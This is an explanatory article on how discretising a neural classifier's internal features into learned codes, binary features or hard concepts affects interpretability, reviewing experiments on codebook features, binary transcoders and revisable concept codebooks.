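# Discrete internal codes and the interpretability of neural classifiers

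## How a classifier's features are made discrete

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts its inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into species of bird, or news stories into world, sports, business and technology. A language model is also a classifier, because at every step it chooses the next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. The network has several layers between the input and the class, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. These numbers represent what the network has detected, and they are normally continuous. Discretisation replaces them with codes from a finite set, called the codebook, which the network learns during training. K is the number of codes in the codebook. Engineers use such codes mostly to compress and generate images and sound. Codes matter to interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their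 outputs, because a person can look up every case in which a code occurred and look for what the cases have in common, which is much harder to do with continuous numbers.

### Why a single activation is hard to read

For a given input, each unit, or neuron, in a layer outputs a number called its activation. All the activations together form a point in activation space, which has one dimension per neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) sets out these standard terms.

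Neural networks are hard to interpret partly because a single neuron often stands for more than one property of the input. For example, one neuron may respond to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and a reading of one feature picks up traces of others. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Features at right angles to one another also produce them whenever their directions don't line up with the neurons.

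Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, measured how much different classes of text share neurons in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For each class in a dataset, they ranked the neurons by activation and kept the top 30 per cent. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the two lists overlapped by more than 60 per cent, far more than two random lists would. But this ranking also favours neurons that activate strongly on any text, so the figure probably overstates how many of the shared neurons have anything to do with sentiment.

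A neuron's meaning can also depend on how strongly it activates. In the same experiments, neuron 1525 of a Llama model was associated mainly with technology news. Stories that activated it near the middle of its range were about microprocessors, while those near the top also covered business, such as price plans for wireless hotspots, and those near the bottom tended towards sport and world affairs. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) illustrate the general problem by asking whether a feature is present if an input activates it at 0.52. A higher value might reflect better evidence for the feature or more of it in the input, and nobody can tell which without working out how the later layers use the number. A code is either active or inactive, so it has no intermediate values to interpret.

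### Vector quantisation, step by step

Vector quantisation is the most common way to get codes. Signal engineers had used it for decades before van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, put it inside a deep network and trained the codebook and the network together. Their network was an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an input and a decoder rebuilds it. In a classifier, the layers that predict the class replace the decoder. Vuong (2025), in *Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning*, formulates the method this way for any prediction task, replacing the autoencoder's reconstruction error with the error on the task.

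The encoder turns the input into a vector z. The network then measures the distance from z to every code, picks the nearest code e, and passes e on in place of z. Nothing else about z goes forward. Take a codebook of three codes in two dimensions, A = (1, 1), B = (4, 1) and C = (2, 4), and three encoder outputs:

| Encoder output | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
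| (3, 1.5) | 2.06 | 1.12 | 2.69 | B = (4, 1) |
| (4.5, 0.5) | 3.54 | 0.71 | 4.30 | B = (4, 1) |
| (2.4, 1.5) | 1.49 | 1.68 | 2.53 | A = (1, 1) |

The outputs (3, 1.5) and (4.5, 0.5) are 1.80 apart but get the same code, so the later layers receive the same input for both. The output (2.4, 1.5) is only 0.6 from (3, 1.5) but gets a different code, because the border between A and B runs between them at a first coordinate of 2.5.

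Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure the rate at which the error changes when a number moves a little. If (3, 1.5) moves a little, the nearest code is still B and the output stays the same, so the encoder gets a gradient of zero and learns nothing. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient at the code (4, 1) and copies it unchanged to the encoder output (3, 1.5). If a smaller first coordinate would reduce the error, the encoder shifts its output to the left, and once the first coordinate falls below 2.5, the next pass selects A. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the method to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and acknowledge that it is biased. The copied gradient has the right sign for a single layer, but this is not guaranteed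 over several layers.

Copying the gradient past the codes leaves the codes themselves without any. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore trained on a loss with three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z] - e \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z - \mathrm{sg}[e] \rVert^2$$

The label sg ("stop gradient") marks a quantity that training treats as fixed in that term. The middle term pulls the chosen code towards the encoder output. The last term, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder output towards the code. Without it, the outputs can keep growing if the codes learn too slowly to catch up. For the output (3, 1.5), the squared distance to B is 1.25, and one step of size 0.1 on the middle term moves B from (4, 1) to (3.8, 1.1). The opposite pull on the encoder output is a quarter as strong when β = 0.25, the setting van den Oord and colleagues used throughout, though they saw little difference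 between 0.1 and 2.0. An alternative rule drops the middle term and moves each code to a running average of the outputs that select it. In the example, B's average would move towards (3.75, 1).

No output in the table selects C, so C receives no update and stays at (2, 4) while everything else moves. When this happens to most of a codebook, researchers call it codebook collapse. *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to drift in the encoder. Each training step changes the encoder, which shifts the outputs for all inputs, including those outside the current batch, but only the selected codes move with them. An output can therefore leave the region around its code, and that code may never be selected again. Larger codebooks tend to have more unused codes, and in September 2026 *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026)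 still treated collapse as an open problem.

*NSVQ* (2026) lists several remedies for idle codes, including overwriting them with current encoder outputs. Lu and colleagues instead let unselected codes move a little as well, and on 30,000 photographs of celebrities they got almost the whole codebook into use. Their task was reconstructing images, so the result does not directly concern classifiers. They also note that methods that reach nearly full use still differ considerably in final quality. This may be partly because a count of used codes doesn't show how unevenly the network uses them. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) describes a codebook in which every code is used but one receives nearly all the selections, and counts this as collapse too. For someone reading explanations, K is therefore only an upper limit on the number of codes the network effectively uses.

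### Four forms of discretisation

The simplest arrangement gives each position in the input one code. Van den Oord and colleagues reduced images of 128 by 128 pixels to a grid of 32 by 32 positions, each assigned one of K = 512 codes. Each choice takes 9 bits, so the grid takes 9,216 bits, about a forty-third of the size of the raw image. In a separate experiment, they trained 128 codes on recorded speech without transcripts, then matched each code to the phoneme it most often accompanied. The codes identified the right phoneme, out of 41, in 49.3 per cent of cases, against 7.2 per cent for codes that carried no information. Codes can evidently correspond roughly to human categories that were not supplied in training, but a reader who relied on these codes' labels would have been wrong about half the time.

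A network can pass on a greater variety of messages by summing several codes. It selects the k codes most similar to the activation vector and passes on their sum. A codebook of 1,000 codes gives 1,000 distinct messages at k = 1 and about 41 billion at k = 4. Tamkin and colleagues built this method into language models and called it codebook features. They measured similarity by the angle between vectors, ignoring length. In the example above, the output (3, 1.5) is closest in angle to B and next closest to A, so with k = 2 the network would pass on their sum, (5, 2). That vector points in nearly the same direction as (3, 1.5) but is much longer, and the later layers have to learn to work with it.

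Binary features allow any number of codes to be active at once. Each feature is a code, and a hard threshold determines whether it is present or absent. Twenty such features give about a million patterns. Researchers developed the straight-through estimator for this sort of threshold before anyone applied it to codebooks. Binary features are easy to confuse with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites another network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Those active features have continuous strengths, so the question of how to interpret a value such as 0.52 remains unless someone adds a threshold.

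Hard concepts are on/off features with names that people chose beforehand. They are used in concept bottleneck models, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced in their present form. The network first predicts concepts such as "red" and then predicts the class from the concepts alone. Most such models pass on probabilities, called soft concepts, while a hard version passes on yes or no. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), the hard version is less prone to leakage (information that reaches the class prediction through a concept without being part of its stated meaning) but may lose detail that the class prediction needs. It also responds better when a person corrects many of its concepts, since a corrected yes or no fully replaces the faulty value and is the kind of input on which the class predictor was trained. Somebody has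 to choose the concepts and label them in the training data, whereas with the other forms people have to work out the meaning afterwards.

### Built-in and fitted codes

Codes can be built into a classifier or placed beside it. When they are built in, the later layers compute the class prediction from them. In the example, those layers receive (4, 1) without the remainder (−1, 0.5) that separated the encoder output from its code, so the prediction depends only on B. The drawback is that the classifier has to be trained with the codes in place. As Tamkin and colleagues concede, one then interprets a new network instead of the original.

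In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) instead fitted a codebook to the last layer of language models that were already trained, then described each code by the tokens assigned to it. They left the models unchanged, so the classifier keeps its original accuracy, but it never receives the codes. It still computes with (3, 1.5), so the remainder (−1, 0.5), which no code records, can change the decision. How much that matters depends on the distortion, which is the error in recovering the original quantity from the codes.

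Some designs are only partly discrete. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) learns a codebook on a frozen image network, then replaces the final, class-predicting part with one that works from the codes. The codebook is finite, but the new part receives a continuous score for how closely some patch of the image resembles each code. A patch that looks a little like two codes therefore contributes to both.

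### Explanations and the people who read them

An explanation of a decision on a single input presents some of the active codes as the grounds for the predicted class, with their positions where position matters. A list of the weights that connect every code to every class instead describes the classifier as a whole.

Explanation length is the number of codes, or of code-and-position pairs, that an explanation cites. An image classifier with one code at each of 1,024 positions has 1,024 pairs available, and an explanation that cites three of them has length 3. Description length is measured in bits and, unlike explanation length, reflects how many alternatives each citation rules out. With a codebook of K = 512 codes, a pair takes 9 bits for the code and 10 for the position, so three pairs take 57 bits. With K = 16, they take 42. An explanation may therefore cite few codes and still require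 its reader to know a very large codebook.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that the codes it cites produced the decision. A plausible explanation may not be faithful because, as Shi and colleagues note, a network need not use a feature that people can describe well. The natural test is to remove or exchange the cited code, run the rest of the classifier again and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. In a similar test, Yu and colleagues removed the cited code's direction from the activations and recorded the change in the classifier's confidence. For news stories, the change averaged 0.726 in RoBERTa, which they had trained further on the task, and 0.028 in a Llama model that they had only prompted. With codes found by plain clustering, the averages were 0.718 and 0.010, so the result here depended far more on the model than on the method of finding codes. The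 low Llama figures might mean that the cited codes had little to do with the answers, or that the same information also lay along directions that were not removed.

A faithful explanation can still be of little use, depending on what the reader is trying to do. Suppose a fruit classifier outputs "apple" and its explanation lists "red" and "round". A reader who wants to predict the classifier's next output only needs codes that go reliably with the outputs, whether or not they cause them. An auditor who has to name the evidence needs the causes, and a merely correlated code would mislead them. A shop assistant who has to spot an error must notice that the fruit is a pear, or that it isn't red. Concept bottleneck models offer a tool for this last task. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes how users can inspect each concept, overwrite a wrong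 one and get a new prediction. Success at one of these tasks doesn't imply success at the others, so testing whether people can guess a classifier's outputs may reveal very little about whether they would catch its mistakes.

If a classifier can represent what it detects only with items from a fixed list, do people who read the selected items understand its decisions better, and does that benefit outweigh what the classifier loses from the restriction?

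## The view that discrete codes make explanations exact

Some researchers expect discrete codes to make explanations exact. A reader could list the inputs that activate a code cited in an explanation, be sure that nothing else passed through at that point in the network, and replace the code with another to see what effect the original had. Tamkin and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in their 2023 experiments with codebook features.

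### The argument

A list of the inputs that activated a code gives a first idea of what it stands for. If a code is active mainly around "candle", "matches" and "lighters", it probably relates to fire. For a neuron, the list depends on a threshold. A list of inputs that activate the neuron above 0.5 leaves out those that activate it at 0.4, even though later layers may still use those weaker activations.

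A single neuron or direction can also represent different features at different activation strengths. Tamkin and colleagues construct an example in which a later layer computes three scores from an activation x (x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7) and responds to the largest. The largest is x at x = 0.5, 2x − 1 at x = 1.5, and 5x − 7 at x = 3. Someone who knew only that the neuron was active couldn't tell these cases apart. Codes don't have this ambiguity, because an active code always contributes the same vector.

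Weak activations cause a related problem. According to Tamkin and colleagues, training pushes most features of a sparse autoencoder towards zero without making them exactly zero, and earlier work had suggested that networks pass important information through such small values. If so, an explanation that lists only the strong features omits part of what the later layers receive. Discrete codes that the network doesn't select contribute nothing, so the list of active codes is complete for that point in the network.

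Even a complete list only shows which codes occur with which inputs, so a reader still has to swap codes to find out which ones the network uses. Swapping is simple because codes have no strength to adjust, whereas people who steer a network by adding a continuous vector often have to try several magnitudes.

Many properties come in degrees. A film review, for example, can be mildly or extremely positive. Tamkin and colleagues share the concern that on/off codes may be unable to record such differences, but they reply that a network can give each level its own code or activate several codes at once. Either way, the reader has to learn several codes instead of one number.

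### Codebooks inside a transformer

The networks in these experiments were transformers, the usual architecture for language models. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads fetch information from earlier tokens and an MLP block processes each token on its own, and both add their outputs to the stream. Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks on these outputs just before they join the stream. Some models had a codebook for every attention head, some for every MLP block, and some for both. In symbols, the cosine similarity of a code to an output a, and the sum that replaces a, are:

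$$\mathrm{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert}, \qquad \hat{a} = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

Here S is the set of the k codes most similar to a. Each code in S enters the sum with weight 1, regardless of how closely it matches a, so each code is either on or off.

The researchers finetuned pretrained models, continuing their training with the codebooks in place. The loss was the sum of the ordinary next-token error and the squared distance between a and its replacement. Cosine similarity ignores length, so without the second term the codes can keep growing and make training unstable.

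The rest of the network had to adapt to the codes. In one comparison on the largest model, finetuning everything gave a next-token accuracy of 46.16 per cent, while training only the codes and freezing the other weights gave 31.22 per cent. The original network evidently didn't already compute with anything close to these codes.

### A test with known hidden states

Nobody knows for certain which features a network ought to represent for ordinary text, so Tamkin and colleagues generated data from a finite-state machine, which moves step by step between a fixed number of states. Their machine had 100 states, each with a two-digit name, and from each state it could move to 10 others with equal probability. The model received only a string of digits, so the path 18, 00, 39 became 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict the next digit, it had to group the digits into states and learn which states could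 follow which.

The transformer had four layers with 128 neurons in each MLP layer. Besides the 100 states, it had to represent 686 possible combinations of a state and the digit after it, too many for each to have its own neuron. The model examined had codebooks of 10,000 codes at both the attention heads and the MLP blocks, with one active code in each codebook.

In the last three MLP layers, the researchers found codes that were active on particular states. Code 2543 in the third layer, for instance, was active on the 0 of state 40. When such a code was active, the machine was in the corresponding state 97.1 per cent of the time on average. For comparison, they searched for the neuron that identified the same state most precisely, with its threshold set to catch the same share of cases as the code. These neurons averaged 70.5 per cent. The comparison is demanding for the codes, because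 each is set against the best neuron for its state. But it included only codes already recognised as state codes. The researchers also found codes with no discernible pattern, so 97.1 per cent isn't the precision of a typical code.

Codes also became less specific towards the output. The first MLP layer used only 11 of its 10,000 codes, and these 11 stood for the individual tokens. The last layer used 247, too few to separate 686 combinations, so many combinations had to share a code. Tamkin and colleagues found that states with a shared code tended to have similar predictions for the next digit, and they suspect that the network merges states once it only needs to predict what comes next. An explanation that cites one of these late codes may therefore be accurate about what the network used without identifying the machine's state.

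The swapping test replaced the active code with one belonging to another state and recomputed the prediction, across 500 random state transitions. Swapping the state codes in the MLP layers moved the predicted probabilities most of the way to those for the other state. Swapping codes for a state plus a digit made the two sets of probabilities almost identical. This is good evidence that the network used the codes as their labels implied.

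Swapping the code in a single MLP layer had a much smaller effect, as did swapping the codes in all the attention layers. The network apparently stored the state in several MLP layers. An explanation that cited the code in only one of them would identify something real, but removing that code would leave the prediction largely unchanged.

### What the clean codes cost

Tamkin and colleagues also measured how well each model had learned the machine. They let it generate sequences and counted how many of its transitions were valid:

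| Where the codebooks are | Active codes (k) | Codebook size (K) | Next-digit accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention only | 1 | 2,000 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 10,000 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 2,000 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 20,000 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 20,000 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

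Next-digit accuracy is low in every row because the machine chooses its next state at random, so even a perfect model would often guess wrong. This measure also does not reflect most of the damage. The model with one active code at both places is only about one point less accurate than the original, but more than a third of its transitions are invalid, compared with about one in thirty for the original. Its transitions are still valid far more often than the 10 per cent expected from picking states at random.

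The state codes, the 97.1 per cent precision and the successful swaps all came from this model, so the clearest codes come from the model that lost the most accuracy. With 128 active codes the accuracy loss almost disappears, but each codebook passes on a sum of 128 vectors. Tamkin and colleagues don't report precision or swapping results for that model, so its codes could be just as clear, or each could mean little without the other 127.

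A model probably loses little from a codebook when the important information can bypass it. This may be why the attention-only model seems to avoid the trade-off, with one active code per head and almost no loss. Its MLP blocks still pass on continuous vectors, and the swaps in the other model suggest that MLP blocks carry most of the information about the state.

### Codes in models of real text

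Tamkin and colleagues finetuned the larger of the two language models, which had 24 layers and 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 dataset. Without codebooks, it predicted the next token correctly 50.52 per cent of the time. With eight active codes at each attention head, its accuracy was 46.68 per cent, about the same as that of an ordinary model three-fifths smaller, with 160 million parameters (46.75 per cent). Raising the number of active codes per head to 64 brought accuracy back up to 48.44 per cent.

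MLP blocks were harder to discretise. With 100 active codes in each, accuracy was 42.47 per cent. It rose to 48.46 per cent when the researchers split each MLP output into 16 pieces and gave every piece its own codebook with 64 active codes, or 1,024 active codes per block. In a small model of children's stories, with one layer and 21 million parameters, accuracy fell only from 59.27 to 57.91 per cent with codes at the attention heads, and did not fall with 100 active codes in the MLP block. Codebooks also made the 410-million-parameter model generate text about half as fast, even with a fast search for the nearest codes.

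For the rest of their analysis, Tamkin and colleagues used the versions with eight active codes at the attention heads. They found codes for months, years in the 2000s, units of area and names beginning with B. They then wrote text-search patterns for some of these features and used them to compare the codes with the best neurons, as they had done for the finite-state machine. The codes had more than 30 per cent higher average precision. They acknowledge that they may have biased the comparison by choosing codes that already looked interpretable and writing the patterns to fit them.

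Most codes in the one-layer model had an understandable meaning, but many in the 24-layer model did not. In its summary of the work, the Stanford AI Lab left open whether more human effort or better training would make those codes readable. Listing every input that activates a code does not explain the code if the inputs have nothing visible in common.

Codes also don't always appear where a reader would look for them. One code in the children's-story model stood for fighting, but it could be active on "the" and not on the word "quarrel" beside it. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later. An explanation that cites this code and its position would then point to "the", which is correct but likely to puzzle anyone who doesn't know that the network may do this.

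To test whether the codes had any influence on the text, the researchers switched on codes for a topic at every token while the model wrote. They either replaced one of the eight active codes at a head or replaced all eight with copies of the topic code, and then counted how many texts contained words related to the topic:

| Topic | No intervention | One code replaced per head | All codes replaced per head |
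|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The topic often appeared only many words later, where it fitted the context. In the version published in 2024, Tamkin and colleagues report steering the gender of pronouns in the same way. These results show that the codes can bring about a topic, but an explanation must also identify what led to a particular prediction when nobody intervened. Replacing every code at a head also removes whatever else the head was passing on. The swaps in the finite-state machine are stronger evidence because they start from the code that was active and compare the entire prediction before and after.

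### Concepts that a person can revise

If codes have stable meanings, people should also be able to correct them. *Neural Concept Binder* (Stammer et al., 2024) presents an image system built for this purpose. An encoder divides an image into slots, ideally one for each object, and divides each slot into blocks, ideally one for each property, such as colour or shape. It learns this without labels, by reconstructing images. A clustering algorithm then groups similar encodings within each block, and each group becomes a code, so A3 is the third code of block A. Each block's codebook stores the average of each group and some typical members. In each block, a new object gets the code of the nearest stored encoding.

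Stammer and colleagues trained a decision tree to name an object's properties from its codes, using CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated images of simple solids in various colours, sizes and materials. With 2,000 training examples, the tree was right 97.26 per cent of the time, against 98.86 per cent for a tree that used the continuous encodings. With only 20 examples, the tree that used codes did better, at 88.57 per cent against 79.11 per cent, perhaps because it had fewer irrelevant differences to ignore.

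A user can look at examples of a code, compare the examples of two codes, or find nearby codes. The user can also replace one of an object's codes and have the decoder draw the result. If a cube becomes a sphere, the code evidently stood for shape. This checks what a code means more directly than guessing from examples, though it tests how the decoder draws the object rather than how a classifier uses the code.

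Revision means editing the codebook. If two codes both stand for purple, the user can merge them. The user can also delete a code whose examples have nothing in common, or add examples for a concept that is missing. To measure what revision achieves, Stammer and colleagues designed Sudoku puzzles in which objects take the place of digits, so that every 1 might be a yellow sphere. The system has to learn the digits from a few example images and then read 51 filled cells. A single misread cell can make the puzzle unsolvable. The table gives the share of puzzles solved, with simpler objects in the first two columns of results:

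| Revision of the codebook | Simple objects, 1 example per digit | Simple objects, 10 examples | Full range of objects, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.13% | 63.21% | 38.24% |
| By GPT-4 | 34.61% | 61.83% | 27.75% |
| By a simulated person | 54.41% | 70.10% | 48.97% |

GPT-4 helped when examples were scarce but did harm on the full range of objects, where it described the images inconsistently and had useful codes deleted. The simulated person improved every result. It was a program that trained a decision tree to predict the objects' true properties and deleted the codes the tree hardly used. No people took part, and people working from pictures might do worse, since the program had the correct labels. The averages also cover only three training runs, with standard deviations of up to 43 points in the columns above. The experiment shows that editing a codebook can change what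 the system gets right, but not whether real users would make the right edits.

Stammer and colleagues also used revision to remove a shortcut. They trained a classifier on images in which all the large cubes of one class were grey. It scored 99.22 per cent on validation images with the same pattern, but only 79.29 per cent when the cubes could be any colour. Setting the codes for grey to zero and retraining the classifier reduced its dependence on colour more than training it to avoid grey in its explanations did. They tried this on only one model, but codes have the practical advantage that a person can find an unwanted property by name and switch it off.

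Stammer and colleagues' explanations of the classifier are less exact than the codes themselves. For the class "large grey cube", the explanation consisted of five codes. One stood for large and four for grey, although one of the four also covered red. They read this as "a large gray object", which leaves out the cube. The omission may be faithful to the classifier, which could do without the shape because neither of the other two classes contained large grey objects. The codes showed what the network had detected without a threshold, but choosing which codes to cite still required one. Stammer and colleagues estimated a continuous importance score for every code and kept those above 0.25, so a different cut-off could have given a different explanation.

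### Work since 2025

Some later work extends discreteness from the features to the computation. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, built a transformer that they can convert into a short Python program. Its residual stream is a list of separate numbers, so features don't overlap. Each component learns which of these numbers to read, starting with a blend of several and gradually narrowing until it reads only the selected ones. An attention head then works like a pointer, for example by copying the value from one position back, and each small MLP usually combines just two numbers. Software searches for a formula that reproduces each MLP, and the formulas and pointers make up the program.

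On one task, the method recovered the rule that compares the last two binary digits and reports whether they differ. This comes closer to an exact explanation than a list of codes, because a reader can run the resulting program. But the tasks are all algorithmic, and nobody has shown that a classifier of photographs or news stories would reduce to a program short enough to read. Zhang and colleagues also prune variables with little weight in the output, so the program approximates the network closely but may not match it on every input. The values may be continuous, which suggests that for these tasks, knowing exactly which values a component reads matters more than restricting them to a finite set.

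Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* that Tamkin and colleagues' work on codebook features left the expense of wide codebooks unsolved. Mack and colleagues' models have a sparse bottleneck before every MLP block, but a fixed formula sets the feature directions, so the network doesn't have to learn or store them. The larger model has 1.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as the largest codebook model. It needed 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the performance that an ordinary model reached after 3 billion, and they estimate that such models cost 8 to 14 times as much to train as ordinary ones. They also report that their models did as well as or better than an ordinary model with a sparse autoencoder on several measures, including steering and targeted interventions.

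They still passed only the selected features to the MLP blocks, but they replaced on/off codes with continuous strengths that can be positive or negative. They found that the positive and negative activations of one feature usually had unrelated meanings, so they count them as two features. This supports the warning by Tamkin and colleagues that a direction can hold more than one feature. Because the strengths are continuous, anyone interpreting the newer models again has to decide what an activation of 0.52 means.

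Others have applied codes to reasoning. Some language models carry out intermediate steps in internal vectors instead of words, which makes the steps hard to follow. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes a codebook for these steps, trained so that the content of the original reasoning can be recovered from the codes. A reader could then see what each step records, but that wouldn't establish that the model's answer depends on it.

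Standards for interventions have become stricter too. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of sparse autoencoders, a feature can point in exactly the right direction and still not have the expected kind of effect. The audit's test takes an input with a single known property, deletes the matching feature, and compares the loss of that property with the average change in all the others. If the two are about equal, the deletion has only caused general damage. By this standard the topic-steering results are incomplete, because Tamkin and colleagues counted mentions of the target topic but did not measure what else changed in the text. On/off codes have no sign, so they avoid one problem that arose in the audit, where the first version of the software ignored whether a feature's match was positive or negative.

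*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) tests codes on real text rather than on the finite-state machine. It measures label purity, the share of a code's tokens that come from its most common class. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, purity ranged from 0.60 to 0.76, where random assignment would give 0.50 with two classes and 0.25 with four. Some codes were much purer. In film reviews, the word "entertainment" received one code in a negative review, with a purity of 0.91, and another in a positive review, with a purity of 0.97. But a reader who inferred the class from a typical code would be wrong in roughly a quarter to two-fifths of cases. Some of these errors don't reflect a flaw in the codes, since a code that consistently marked commas would still score close to chance.

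## The view that discretisation moves information out of sight

Training rewards a network for accuracy, so the network tends to keep whatever information its predictions need. This is why some researchers doubt that discrete codes make explanations exact. They argue that if the codes block one route for this information, training will create another, which may be harder to read than the first.

Suppose a feature can now only be on or off, but the later layers of the network need to distinguish a strength of 0.3 from one of 0.9. Training can restore the difference by making a second feature turn on whenever the strength would have been 0.9, much as Tamkin and colleagues expected for properties that come in degrees. But the second feature may do the same for hundreds of other features, and it would then be active on inputs that have nothing visible in common.

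### Features forced to 0 or 1

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tested on/off features on SmolLM2, a family of small language models. They began with a common kind of sparse autoencoder, which computes a strength for every feature in its dictionary, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. It then multiplies each remaining feature's vector by its strength and adds up the results to reconstruct the model's activations. Quirke and colleagues inserted one extra step, which replaces every positive strength with 1:

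$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{Binarise}\big[\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big] + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The reconstruction is now a sum of at most k vectors and a constant. They made the same change to transcoders, which have the same structure but predict the output of an MLP block from its input. Most of their results come from skip-transcoders, which also add a linear function of the input to the prediction. This linear path stays continuous, so even the binary skip-transcoders were only partly discrete.

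One continuous feature in the 135-million-parameter model illustrates the problem that binary features were meant to solve. In the top seven-tenths of its range, it was active inside the documentation text of Python programs. At lower strengths, it was active in many kinds of text unrelated to code. A description based on its strongest activations would therefore be wrong about its weak ones. A binary feature has no weak activations because it is either on or off.

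To find out whether binary features were easier to describe, the researchers sampled 100 features from each of four layers, or 400 for each transcoder or autoencoder. Another language model, Llama 3.1, read 40 passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. Llama then used the description to sort 50 passages that activated the feature from 50 random passages that didn't. In the "detection" version of this test it judged whole passages, and in the "fuzzing" version it judged whether a highlighted token belonged to the feature. The score is:

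$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

Here a is the number of activating examples that Llama correctly identifies, b the number of non-activating examples that it wrongly accepts, and c the number of activating examples that it misses. If Llama identifies 40 of the 50 activating examples and wrongly accepts 10 non-activating ones, the score is 80 / (80 + 10 + 10) = 0.8.

In the 135-million-parameter model, binary skip-transcoders matched or beat continuous ones on the average fuzzing score in every layer and at every k. But when Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it was active, the binary versions often did worse, because they had a small group of very dense features that tended to score low. In layer 9, the most frequent binary feature was active on more than half of 10 million tokens, while no continuous feature was active on more than 10 per cent.

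Weighting can change the average considerably. Suppose 99 features are each active on 0.1 per cent of tokens and score 0.9, while one is active on half of all tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.57, because the dense feature accounts for five-sixths of all activations. The weighted figure is usually more relevant to someone reading explanations, since a feature active on half of all tokens will often appear in the list of active codes.

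Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once held in low strengths has moved into these dense features. They did not test this directly, but they did test whether the model needs features that are hard to describe. They sorted the features of one binary transcoder into groups by score, with about the same number of activations in each group, then switched off one group at a time. Almost every group affected next-token prediction equally, but two groups with very high scores mattered more. The features that Llama could not describe well therefore contributed to the model's predictions, though they may not carry the information that low strengths once held.

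### Results that favour binary features

Another of their tests, sparse probing, asks how well a small classifier can recognise a known concept from only a few features. This is close to what an explanation of a classifier needs, because the relevant evidence has to fit into a short list. The table gives average scores over three training runs for the 135-million-parameter model, before and after a short finetuning to make the transcoders disturb the language model less:

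| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, finetuned | Binary, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

Quirke and colleagues report figures in which the binary versions were ahead in three of the four layers both before and after finetuning, although they write that these versions fell behind before it. The deficit in layer 0 may not be inherent to binary features, because a variant that picks the strongest feature from each of k groups scored 69.5 there. Whatever information moved into the dense features was apparently not about these concepts.

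Binary features also did better in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Their fuzzing score was 0.801 against 0.658 even after weighting, and their detection score was 0.702 against 0.670. Quirke and colleagues trained only one pair of transcoders for this comparison, so it can't overturn the results for the smaller model, but it leaves open whether the problem shrinks as models grow.

No person judged these features. Llama both wrote and scored the descriptions, and the researchers found a case in which the scores were too generous. A binary feature for words about searching had perfect scores on both tests, but it was inactive on one occurrence of "Search" in a list of book titles and missed similar words elsewhere. The test could not detect these misses because its negative examples were random passages, which seldom mention searching. A reader who trusted the description would wrongly conclude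 that a text did not mention searching whenever the feature was inactive.

Quirke and colleagues do not recommend binary features for most purposes, because these also reconstruct the activations less accurately and do more damage to next-token prediction. They also suggest that networks may always have some features with mixed meanings, which training can move but not eliminate, though they say they cannot prove it. One remedy they propose is to mix binary and continuous features, because only some concepts come in degrees.

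Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that dense features are unavoidable. Their autoencoder also has on/off features, but they add a penalty that depends on how often each feature is active across a batch of inputs, rather than fixing how many may be active at once. By their formula, a feature active for half the batch adds 0.5 to the penalty, while one active for one input in a hundred adds about 0.07. A second penalty discourages features from being active together. Quirke and colleagues' method limits how many features each token can activate, but the same feature can still be active for nearly every token.

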